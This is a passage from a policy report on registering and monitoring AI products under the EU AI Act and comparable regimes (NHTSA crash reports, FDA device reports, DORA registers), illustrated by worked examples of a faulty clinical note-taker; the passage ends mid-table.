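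The Act gives public bodies a reason to check the database. Under Article 26, a public authority that finds a high-risk system isn't registered must not use it and must tell the vendor or distributor. A vendor that failed to register would risk losing its public customers, even if no regulator noticed.

Public bodies can still register only the systems they know they use. The deployer's form also has no field for the system's version or the number of people it affects.

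Entries for uses in law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, while those for critical infrastructure systems will go into national registers.

Private deployers don't register unless they act on behalf of a public body. However, Article 27 requires both public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) of the results. A private school could fall under this rule, so the authority might learn which private schools use a grading tool, although the public database wouldn't show them.

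### Five products and their users

Suppose the five institutions below are in the EU and the registration duties fully apply. The grading tool evaluates pupils' work, the screener ranks job applicants, and the chatbot answers general questions about council services.

| Product and user | Annex III use? | Product in the database? | User in the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading tool in a state school | Yes, education | Yes | Yes |
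| Same grading tool in a private school | Yes, education | Yes | No |
| CV screener at a small firm | Yes, recruitment | Yes | No |
| AI note-taker in a clinic | No | No | No |
| Council chatbot | No | No | No |

If the grading tool marked some pupils unfairly, a regulator could use the database to contact the state schools that had it, but would have to ask the vendor which private schools did. The distinction between state and private schools is not always clear, since many European countries have publicly funded schools under private management. Such a school would have to register if it counted as a public authority or acted on behalf of one.

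A job applicant could learn the CV screener's name and purpose from its entry, but not which employers use it. Under New York's law, by contrast, employers post their audits but don't have to name the product.

The clinic's note-taker isn't in the database because Annex III doesn't list the drafting of medical records. Some note-takers may be medical devices, and under Holistic AI's *Article 6* text, a device that needs an outside assessment is a high-risk AI system. Such a note-taker would still be absent, because regulated products don't go into this database. If the 900 example clinics were all in the EU, the database wouldn't list the clinics or their note-taker.

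The council chatbot's provider has a different duty. Since August 2, 2026, it has had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but nobody has to tell a regulator about the chatbot. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the duty to inform people applies to any organisation that has developed a chatbot under its own brand, so a council could be the provider of its own chatbot.

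A small change in a system's purpose can change what the vendor and council must file. If the council's chatbot assessed whether residents qualified for benefits, that use would fall under Annex III, and both vendor and council would have to register. The Commission's draft suggests that software which only shows a benefits officer the relevant rules could qualify for the exemption. The vendor would then file the short form, and the council would file nothing.

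Users can also change a product's purpose. Under Article 25, an institution that uses a general product for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. A school that used an ordinary chatbot to mark exams might take on the vendor's duties, including registration. Few schools are likely to realise this, and the chatbot company would have nothing to register if it never intended its product for grading.

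### Should exempt products be in the database?

The Commission's original proposal for the amendment, in November 2025, would have ended registration for Annex III products that vendors had judged not to be high-risk. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this and agreed on a shorter registration form instead.

The main argument for dropping registration was cost. If the vendor's assessment is right, these products pose no significant risk, and the vendor must document that assessment anyway. Authorities can ask to see it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. A database full of minor tools could also make the important entries harder to find, although a filter would solve that.

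Opponents worried about vendors whose assessments are wrong. The EU's data protection authorities argued in a January 2026 joint opinion that dropping registration would weaken accountability and encourage vendors to claim exemptions they didn't deserve. The final regulation calls registration of these products "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but describes the shorter form as more proportionate.

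The opponents had the better argument. A vendor that claims the exemption escapes nearly all the duties for high-risk systems, and so do its customers. State schools, for example, would no longer have to register their use of an exempt grading tool. One vendor's mistaken assessment could remove hundreds of public users from the database. If the vendor didn't have to register either, an authority would probably learn of the product only through a complaint, and complaints were rare in New York.

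The compromise keeps a list from which authorities can pick assessments to inspect, but the deletions make it harder to choose well. A Portuguese authority can't filter exempt products by whether they are on sale in Portugal. A school can see that a vendor relied on the condition for preparatory tasks, but not why the vendor thought its essay-sorting tool was only preparatory. The Commission's draft encourages buyers to check the database for exemptions, and those who do will have to ask the vendor for the explanation.

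Vendors could have filled in the deleted fields with little work. They know where they sell their products, and they could have drawn the summary from the assessment they already have to write.

### When do the duties start?

The amended timetable has these main dates:

- August 2, 2026: the Act applies in general, with exceptions.
- December 2, 2027: most duties begin for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as grading tools and CV screeners.
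- August 2, 2028: most duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products.
- August 2, 2030: vendors and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply.

The delay does not clearly cover registration. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113* text, the later dates apply to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so it formally began on the general date of August 2, 2026.

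Vendors can probably do little with the registration requirement yet. The Section 1 rules for deciding which products are high-risk and for claiming the exemption don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A vendor also can't meaningfully declare that its product meets requirements that don't yet apply. Cooley's list of duties that the amendment left on schedule includes chatbot disclosure but not registration. The most sensible reading is that registration will take practical effect in December 2027, although the regulation doesn't say so directly.

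The Commission doesn't appear to have opened the database. Its FAQ page explains how to prove a company's identity and fill in the form, but it gives no opening date and is hosted on what looks like a test site. There are no public figures for registered products or users.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the main duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could sell its first copy of a CV screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new customers for years without registering it.

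How long this protection lasts will depend on what authorities consider a significant change. Vendors often update their AI products, so many could lose the protection quickly. But a vendor has a reason to describe each update as minor.

Public authorities' older systems lose the protection in August 2030 at the latest. The regulation seems to apply this date only to older systems, although Cooley describes it as an extended deadline for any high-risk system intended for public authorities. A state school that buys a new grading tool in 2028 would have to register its use straight away, while one with an unchanged tool from 2026 could wait until 2030. A private school's unchanged tool has no deadline.

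### Monitoring products and reporting incidents

Article 72 of the Act also requires vendors of high-risk products to have a system for collecting and analysing data on how each product performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. The system must be based on a written plan. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped a compulsory template for the plan and that the Commission will publish a voluntary one by September 2, 2027.

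The monitoring data stay with the vendor unless an authority asks for them or something serious happens. Under Article 73, the vendor has to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
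- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The vendor has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the vendor or deployer learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

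Vendors depend on deployers to notice most problems. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the vendor immediately, and then the distributor and the authority. Private deployers have this duty too, so a private school that never appears in the database still has to report.

Pooling reports at the vendor could reveal faults that no single institution would recognise. Suppose 900 schools each use a tool to grade 5,000 essays a year, and it makes a serious marking error in one essay out of 10,000. The average school would have one such error every two years, while all the schools together would have

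900 × 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 450 errors a year.

If teachers caught one error in ten and reported half of those, the vendor would receive about 22 reports a year. That could be enough to spot a pattern, such as low marks for pupils who use a particular dialect.

The authority might hear about none of these errors. A wrong grade is not in itself a serious incident, so the vendor would have to report the errors only if it concluded that the pattern amounted to discrimination or another breach of fundamental rights. It has a commercial reason to treat them as 22 separate mistakes. Schools can report serious incidents directly to the authority, but each has seen only its own case.

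The duties also don't cover products outside the high-risk categories. If the clinic's note-taker isn't high-risk, Article 73 doesn't require its vendor to report even a fatal error. Medical device rules may require a report if the note-taker is a medical device.

Even a compulsory report may not go to the country where the harm occurred. The amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for many systems whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Vendors report serious incidents with these systems to the AI Office, which must then inform the member state where the vendor or its legal representative is based. If a Portuguese school had a serious incident with such a product from an Irish vendor, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland but would not have to inform Portugal.

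Many national authorities aren't ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five of the 27 member states as having notified the Commission of a single point of contact, and three more as awaiting a final national decision. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents in September 2025, but had not published the final guidance when the Forum updated its timeline the following summer.

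An incident report doesn't include the vendor's full customer list, but an authority investigating a product can ask for one. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lets authorities demand details of a product's distribution network, and the amendment gives the AI Office power to inspect a vendor's books and data. Under Article 20, a vendor that finds its high-risk system breaks the rules must also correct or withdraw it and, where applicable, inform deployers. A regulator that already suspects a product can therefore probably trace its known customers. The database would be more useful to a regulator that hasn't yet found the fault and wants to see which products are widespread.

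### China and Colorado

China has required some companies to file details of their algorithms since March 2022. Whether a company must file depends mainly on its service's potential to influence public opinion or mobilise people, rather than on a list of sensitive uses like the EU's. The company must file its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch, and report any changes within ten working days. In 2023 China extended the duty to generative AI services offered to the public that have the same potential influence.

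The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of filed algorithms. A popular public chatbot would normally appear there, but a grading tool that a company supplies only to schools might not. The filing describes the service but doesn't list the institutions that use it. A regulator dealing with a faulty product could identify the company, as in the EU, but would then have to ask it which institutions are its customers.

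Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions in areas such as education, employment, health care and government services. Vendors had to give deployers information about a system's training data, limits and testing, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems they sold. The act did not create a public database of products.

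The act also covered faults found after a sale. A vendor that discovered its system had caused, or had probably caused, discrimination was to notify the state's attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. A credible report from one deployer could trigger the same duty, so a complaint by one school could lead to a warning for the others using the system.

These duties come from the 2024 text. In August 2025, the legislature postponed their start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. Businesses were still pressing for further changes, so a vendor or buyer in Colorado should check the law now in force.

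Colorado's notice would have reached small institutions directly, including private ones, without a regulator first having to list them. But it applied only to discrimination, so an AI note-taker that recorded the wrong drug equally often for every group of patients would not have triggered it. And a vendor can warn only the deployers it knows about, which may leave out institutions whose staff use free accounts.

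## How well does compulsory reporting work for cars, medical devices and bank technology?

The AI Act's duty to report incidents is too new to show whether compulsory reporting works, but three other reporting regimes are already in use. In the United States, companies report crashes involving automated driving, and manufacturers report faults in medical devices. In the EU, financial firms report their technology contracts. The crash reports have led to at least one investigation, and the contract reports helped supervisors identify 19 vendors that the financial sector depends on. The device reports have revealed much less about AI products.

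### Crashes involving automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, first ordered companies to report these crashes in June 2021. It served the order on 108 companies, including car makers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA chooses which companies must report, whereas under the AI Act a vendor first decides whether its own product is high-risk. But a new company has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it to the list.

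The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on the consequences, as set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

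| Consequence | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or no other vehicle was involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

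The company must report the crash regardless of its cause, even if the other driver ran a red light. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A vendor under the AI Act can wait longer, because it can first look into whether its system was the likely cause.

NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines since 2021. The first version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). The 2023 amendment added a five-day report for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The 2025 amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, gave companies five days for serious crashes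 and moved the rest to monthly reports. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and usually lets one company report for everyone involved in making the vehicle.

Most of these changes cut paperwork without losing much information. The exception is that companies no longer have to file in months when they have nothing new to report, so a month without a report may mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. New York City has the same problem with employers that publish no audit.

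NHTSA can impose much larger penalties for failing to report than New York can. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its first reports on a crash in San Francisco omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

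### What the agency does with the reports

NHTSA's investigators look for crashes that resemble one another. In its 2026 filing on the order, the agency explains that such patterns, or repeated problems with one vehicle or system, may point to a safety defect.

A few reports, collected in one place, can reveal a pattern that no single driver could see. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after it found four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are far too few to estimate how often the software fails in poor visibility, but they were enough for investigators to ask why it had failed in similar conditions each time.

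The agency is also investigating comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The order names comma.ai as a company that must report, but its reports may not have prompted the investigation, since NHTSA also receives complaints from the public.

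Each report identifies the vehicle by make, model, model year and vehicle identification number. It also gives the version of the automated feature, which most of the registers and forms for public-sector AI leave out. The agency publishes the data every month and adds codes to link reports about the same crash.

The public sees less of these reports than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to keep three fields secret: the feature's version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified further deaths from the filings but question how much the public can learn from redacted records. The redactions would make it harder for a buyer, though not for an NHTSA investigator, to find out whether the version on sale is the one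 that crashed.

### Why the counts can't rank car makers

The first large release of data, in June 2022, contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla reported 273 of them, or 70%, but that does not show that its system was the most dangerous.

Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company. Some other makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and they may never find out that driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone, and that the reports aren't statistically representative of all crashes.

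The agency also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose maker A reports 100 crashes and maker B reports 20. A's cars drove a billion miles with the system on, and B's drove 100 million. The rates are

A: 100 ÷ 1,000 million miles = 1 crash per 10 million miles

B: 20 ÷ 100 million miles = 2 crashes per 10 million miles.

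Company B reports a fifth as many crashes as Company A but has twice the crash rate. If B heard about only half of its crashes and A heard about all of its own, B's true rate would be four times A's. NHTSA's data doesn't show each company's mileage or the share of crashes it missed.

A vendor of cloud software could report total use, the missing denominator, more easily than many car makers could. The vendor of the hypothetical note-taker processes every note on its own servers, so it could report the 19.8 million notes drafted on the same form as the errors. An authority would still have to estimate how many errors went unnoticed.

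### What US device makers report

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The AI Act's reporting duty does not cover many such near misses.

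Device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* notes that doctors and patients may report but don't have to. The FDA's definition of a user facility excludes doctors' offices, so the law doesn't require a small practice to file anything. The manufacturer must report what it learns, but it may learn of a problem only if someone at the practice complains.

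*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of these reports for AI devices. It covers 823 FDA-cleared devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023, an average of little more than one per device.

Two types of product accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but this is hard to reconcile with its table, in which the four largest product categories add up to 82%. On either figure, regulators had received almost no reports about most AI devices.

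The devices with few reports may have worked well, or their users may not have noticed or reported the faults. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers with many reports may have been more diligent about reporting. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

### Missing and misleading information

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% didn't give the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, 90% of reports lacked the location, 22% the date and 13% the reporter's occupation. Location matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a model that works in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

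Manufacturers couldn't always fill these gaps, and in two cases a tighter deadline would not have helped. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help its staff investigate, and in the other case the user never replied to repeated messages.

The categories can also mislead. Two reports recorded deaths, but in both cases the person who contacted the manufacturer gave no reason to think the device was responsible. A report of an injury after a false negative heart test turned out to concern an analyst's mistake, not the software. A monitoring platform had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but they described emergency alerts that never reached staff. Sorting the database by number of reports would have put that platform near the bottom.

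Some AI faults don't show up in individual cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. A doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy has no reason to report a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. The fault appears only when someone compares the predictions with the results for all 100 patients. Manufacturers would have to look for such errors themselves. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about changes to training data and to the conditions in which customers use a device.

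Reports that concern AI are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* found no AI-specific codes in the standard names for devices, and the automated language analysis it tried wasn't accurate enough, so it screened reports by hand. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* retrieved reports by searching for manufacturer and device names. Neither method would find a fault in an AI product that the searcher didn't already know about.

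The study's data end in 2023, before most current generative products reached clinics, so the number of reports may have risen since. More reports alone would not supply the missing denominator.

### How recalls reach customers

US device law is more useful once a manufacturer has found a fault. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. Its report must identify the device and list the customers it supplied, with their addresses and the number of devices each received. The FDA also expects the company to contact those customers promptly and check that they have acted, and expects distributors to pass the warning on.

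A regulator therefore gets a customer list without having to maintain one. Devices also carry a unique identifier, which must include the version number for software that customers download. With the list and the identifier, the FDA can tell which customers have the faulty release, if the company's records are accurate.

The FDA can order closer tracking of a device if its failure would probably have serious health consequences, if it stays in the body for more than a year, or if it keeps patients alive outside a hospital. The manufacturer of a tracked implant must be able to tell the FDA within ten working days of a request which patient has it. The agency uses this power mainly for physical products such as pacemakers and heart valves, so it makes little difference to most AI software.

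A company's duty to hand over customer names starts only when it acts on a fault, so the duty doesn't help an authority that suspects a fault the company denies. The duty also applies only to medical devices, and many AI note-takers don't count as medical devices in the UK.

### A register that the banks fill in

Reports on bank technology come from the firms that use it, not from its vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each bank, insurer and other financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). The firms send their registers to national supervisors, who pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions.

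Supervisors need common identifiers to combine the filings. If one bank writes "Amazon Web Services", another writes "AWS" and a third names an Amazon subsidiary in Luxembourg, a simple search would count one vendor as three. Firms therefore identify a corporate vendor by an official code, such as the Legal Entity Identifier, and name its ultimate parent company. Many products appeared under several names in Utah's list of school software because it had no such code.

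The register also covers important subcontractors, so it can reveal dependence that a list of direct contracts would miss. Suppose 40 of 100 insurers have a contract with a cloud company and another 35 use claims software that runs on its servers. If the cloud company failed, 75 insurers would be at risk, but a count of direct contracts would include only 40. The same method could work for AI vendors that build their products on one company's language model.

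ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities, working with national supervisors, used the first registers to assess how much the financial system relied on each vendor, whether the vendor supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities then notified the vendors they considered critical and gave them a chance to object. The process ran from April to November 2025, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

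On November 18, 2025, European supervisors designated 19 vendors as critical technology providers under DORA. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the list includes cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialist financial technology. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the 19. Supervisors can now examine how these companies manage risk, instead of leaving each bank to question them separately.

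It is less certain how much influence this gives supervisors over companies based outside the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Britain has a parallel scheme, in which the Treasury designates critical suppliers and three regulators oversee them. It covered nine suppliers by November 2026, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

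Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers were also likely to come under direct oversight as financial firms grow more dependent on them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Supervisors can consider this partly because they already receive the contracts that would show the dependence.

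The process finds vendors whose failure would disrupt the financial system, rather than faulty products. A company with 900 small customers would probably not count as critical, however bad its software was. The register also classifies services by broad type, such as data analysis or cloud software, and doesn't track each release. It is unlikely to include an account that an employee opened without telling anyone.

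### Errors in the early filings

Even financial firms, which are used to filing with regulators, struggled with the register at first. In a 2024 trial run, the European authorities checked nearly 1,000 registers against 116 data-quality rules. Only 6.5% passed every check. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many registers were close to usable, but one wrong vendor code can hide a contract from a search.

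Supervisors were still sending many requests for corrections in the weeks after the March 31, 2026 deadline, according to Identigate's *DORA Register 2026* (2026). It relies on accounts from compliance teams and gives no error rate, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistakes were. Registers like this probably need automatic checks and a second round of questions, and a supervisor without the staff to send those questions would have to use data that still contained errors.

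Financial firms also have to report major ICT incidents, meaning unplanned events that compromise the security of their systems and do serious damage. They reported 3,383 in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate number of firms:

3,383 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 19,000.

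Supervisors can calculate this average because financial firms must be authorised or registered, so the authorities know who should be reporting. But the average combines large banks with very small firms. The law firm Pillsbury notes that reporting practices varied across the EU and that supervisors treat many reports as a sign of mature reporting rather than weak systems. Problems with outside suppliers caused nearly a third of the incidents, or about 1,100.

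These reports would probably miss a faulty AI model that kept running. If a credit-scoring model rejected the wrong applicants without any outage or security problem, a bank would have little reason to treat this as an ICT incident.

### What a school or council regulator lacks

The three regimes depend on several conditions, and schools and councils meet only some of them:

| Condition | Cars | Medical devices | Bank technology | Schools and councils |
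|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common identifier | Vehicle number and feature version | Device identifier | Vendor's legal identifier | For institutions, but seldom for AI products |
| Staff who follow up filings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few, and with other duties |
| Penalty for not filing | Up to $27,874 a day | Yes | Yes | Usually no duty to file |
| Denominator | No mileage | No count of uses | Number of firms | Number of institutions, but not of uses |
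| An event people notice | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Often not |

An education regulator has one advantage over NHTSA in that it knows how many institutions there are. England gives every school a reference number, and American school districts have federal identification codes. If every school or district had to file a list of its AI products, the regulator could see at once which had not, as a bank supervisor can. An authority responsible for small firms couldn't do this because it doesn't know which of them use AI.

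AI products have no equivalent number. The EU database may provide one for high-risk systems, but it will not cover most AI products used in schools and councils. A regulator could require vendors to show a product code and version number on the screen and the invoice. This would cost little, and school secretaries would not have to work out a product's actual name.

Staff are harder to provide, as New York's superficial checks under its hiring law showed. A school inspectorate that received thousands of product lists would need people to check them, question schools that made errors and call vendors. Filing would also take more effort for a school than for a bank, which already employs people to deal with its supervisors.

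Fining a public institution is awkward, because a school that paid $27,874 would have less to spend on pupils. It makes more sense to penalize the vendor, which already has the customer list and a count of uses. Vendors can't name the employer of every teacher with a free account, but the bank register is also limited by what firms know about their own staff.

Identifiers and fines would not deal with errors that people don't notice. A crash leaves a damaged car, and a bank outage brings complaints within minutes, but a clinical note that omits an allergy looks like any other note. Even if a vendor passed on every report the same day, the authority would still miss most of these errors unless someone also checked a sample of notes.

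## How would each remedy handle the same faulty product?

Suppose the vendor of the invented note-taker sends all 900 clinics an update on the same day. In one in every 20,000 notes, the new release leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned. The rest of the note reads normally, so a doctor who relies on it months later could prescribe a drug that is dangerous for that patient.

### One omission in 20,000 notes

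A clinic that produces 22,000 notes a year can expect

22,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.1 omissions a year,

and the 900 clinics together can expect 990. Assume that somebody notices one omission in 20, which is a guess, since there appear to be no measurements. A single clinic then notices 0.055 omissions a year, so it waits about 18 years for its first. All the clinics together notice 49.5 a year, or roughly one a week.

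In the first year about 48 clinics would notice an omission, but only one or two of them would notice a second. The rest would have one bad note and could not tell a new fault from an ordinary error. A central desk that received every report could tell the difference. If the old release omitted an allergy once in 200,000 notes, the desk would have received about five reports a year, and the update would raise that to one a week. Staff could trace the cause sooner if each report gave the date and the software's release number.

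Stanciuc describes a note that said a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A patient who reads the first note will probably be puzzled by it, but the error in the second is harder to notice because the note looks complete. Pooled complaints have already drawn attention to such errors once, without any formal system. Healthwatch England began its research on note-takers after patients told local Healthwatch offices about mistakes in their records.

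The desk's speed depends on how many of the noticed omissions reach it. Assume that it investigates after four reports, the number that prompted the US investigation of Tesla, and needs another week to confirm the fault and warn the clinics. On average, this gives:

| Share of noticed omissions that clinics report | Time until the fourth report | Time until the warning | Omissions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
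| All | 4.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 99 |
| Half | 8.4 weeks | 9.4 weeks | 179 |
| One in ten | 42 weeks | 43 weeks | 819 |

### The fault under a public register

A register wouldn't help anyone detect the omissions. Clinics would list the software they use, not the errors they find, so the 48 clinics that noticed something would still have nowhere to send a report. But if an outside researcher found the fault and told the regulator, the regulator could email every clinic in the register that afternoon.

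The regulator could warn only the clinics that had filled in an entry. In the Dutch register, 57% of municipalities have at least one entry. At that rate, the regulator could warn 513 clinics, and the other 387 would go on producing about 426 omissions a year. Only 12.5% of London's boroughs have a record in the UK repository, and at that rate about 787 clinics would get no warning. The number of clinics left unwarned could be higher in both cases, because a clinic with an entry only for some other product would count as taking part.

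The register's main advantage here is that the clinics write the entries themselves, so the vendor's silence would not affect the list. English general practices currently have no duty to write entries, although CDEI guidance mentions a plan to extend the requirement from central government to the broader public sector over time. The extended requirement would still not cover private clinics.

### The fault under procurement standards

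Procurement standards are the only one of the three remedies designed to catch the fault before it reaches a patient, because a contract can require the vendor to test each update before release. But the test has to suit the fault. If the vendor checked ordinary notes, the rule of three implies it would need 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. At ten minutes a note and $100 an hour, that would cost $1 million, almost a quarter of what the 900 clinics pay in a year.

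A test aimed at allergies would be far cheaper. If patients mention a drug allergy in one consultation out of 100, the faulty release drops one mention in 200, so 600 recordings that include an allergy would give the same 95% chance. Checking those notes would cost $10,000 at the same rate, and probably less, because the reviewer would look for only one fact in each. But somebody has to think to test for allergies beforehand, and the test would miss an update that dropped doses.

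Few clinics acting alone could insist on such a test. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes the same difficulty in San Antonio, a much larger buyer. Royall's team ran nearly 30 pilots and then put its own AI requirements into the city's contracts, but found it had too little influence on the market. Royall proposes writing performance benchmarks for particular uses into cooperative contracts, so that a vendor that meets them can sell to many cities at once. For other risky purchases, such as water treatment chemicals, accredited laboratories test the product first. Royall notes that AI has no equivalent yet. The note-taker's vendor would therefore probably have to run the allergy test itself.

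If the test missed the fault, the clinics would depend on the vendor to warn them. A contract could require a warning within, say, two working days of the vendor confirming a fault. A vendor that wanted to hide the fault could tell each clinic that complained that its case was an isolated error, and the other clinics would never hear of it. With 900 separate contracts, only the vendor could list all the customers. A shared contract would help, because the lead buyer, such as NHS England Midlands, would have a record of the orders.

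### The fault under vendor reporting

Now assume the vendor has to file its customer list with a regulator every three months, showing which release each clinic uses. It also has to pass on every error report. If clinics reported everything they noticed, the vendor would receive about one complaint a week. Once the vendor or the regulator recognised the pattern, either could warn all 900 clinics on the same day.

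The reporting duty is mostly hypothetical for the note-taker in this example, because it isn't a medical device. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains that manufacturers of medical devices report serious incidents to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells NHS organisations to pay close attention to what their product can do and to check its certification if it needs any. A clinic that mistook its product for a medical device might assume that the vendor was reporting errors to the MHRA when the vendor had no duty to.

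The remedy is also weak against a vendor that doesn't share the complaints it receives. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk products to report serious incidents to the vendor first. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes that they report to the vendor and the authority at the same time. It would also require the authority to open an evaluation when a deployer has credible evidence that a system might need to be stopped, and to give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Under this proposal, the regulator in the example would receive the weekly reports directly.

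*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies another gap in the same law, which requires a vendor to investigate after an incident but does not specifically require it to report what it found. The note-taker's vendor could trace the omissions to the update, correct them in the next release and never mention the notes the update had already damaged.

Even after a prompt warning, the notes written since the update would need attention. After five weeks, each clinic would have about 2,200 of them, with an average of 0.11 omitted allergies per clinic, so nine in ten clinics would have none. Checking every note by hand would take each clinic about 370 hours. If the vendor still had the recordings, it could run them through the corrected software and send each clinic a list of notes in which an allergy appeared only in the new version. If the vendor had deleted the recordings for privacy, the clinics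 might have to compare the notes with allergies elsewhere in the patients' records, or ask the patients.

A customer list that the regulator already holds is much more useful than a right to ask for one, because the regulator could warn the clinics while the vendor was still disputing the fault. If vendors filed quarterly, the list would miss the newest customers, so a vendor that gained ten clinics a month could have up to 30 that the regulator didn't yet know about.

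| | Public register | Procurement standards | Vendor reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
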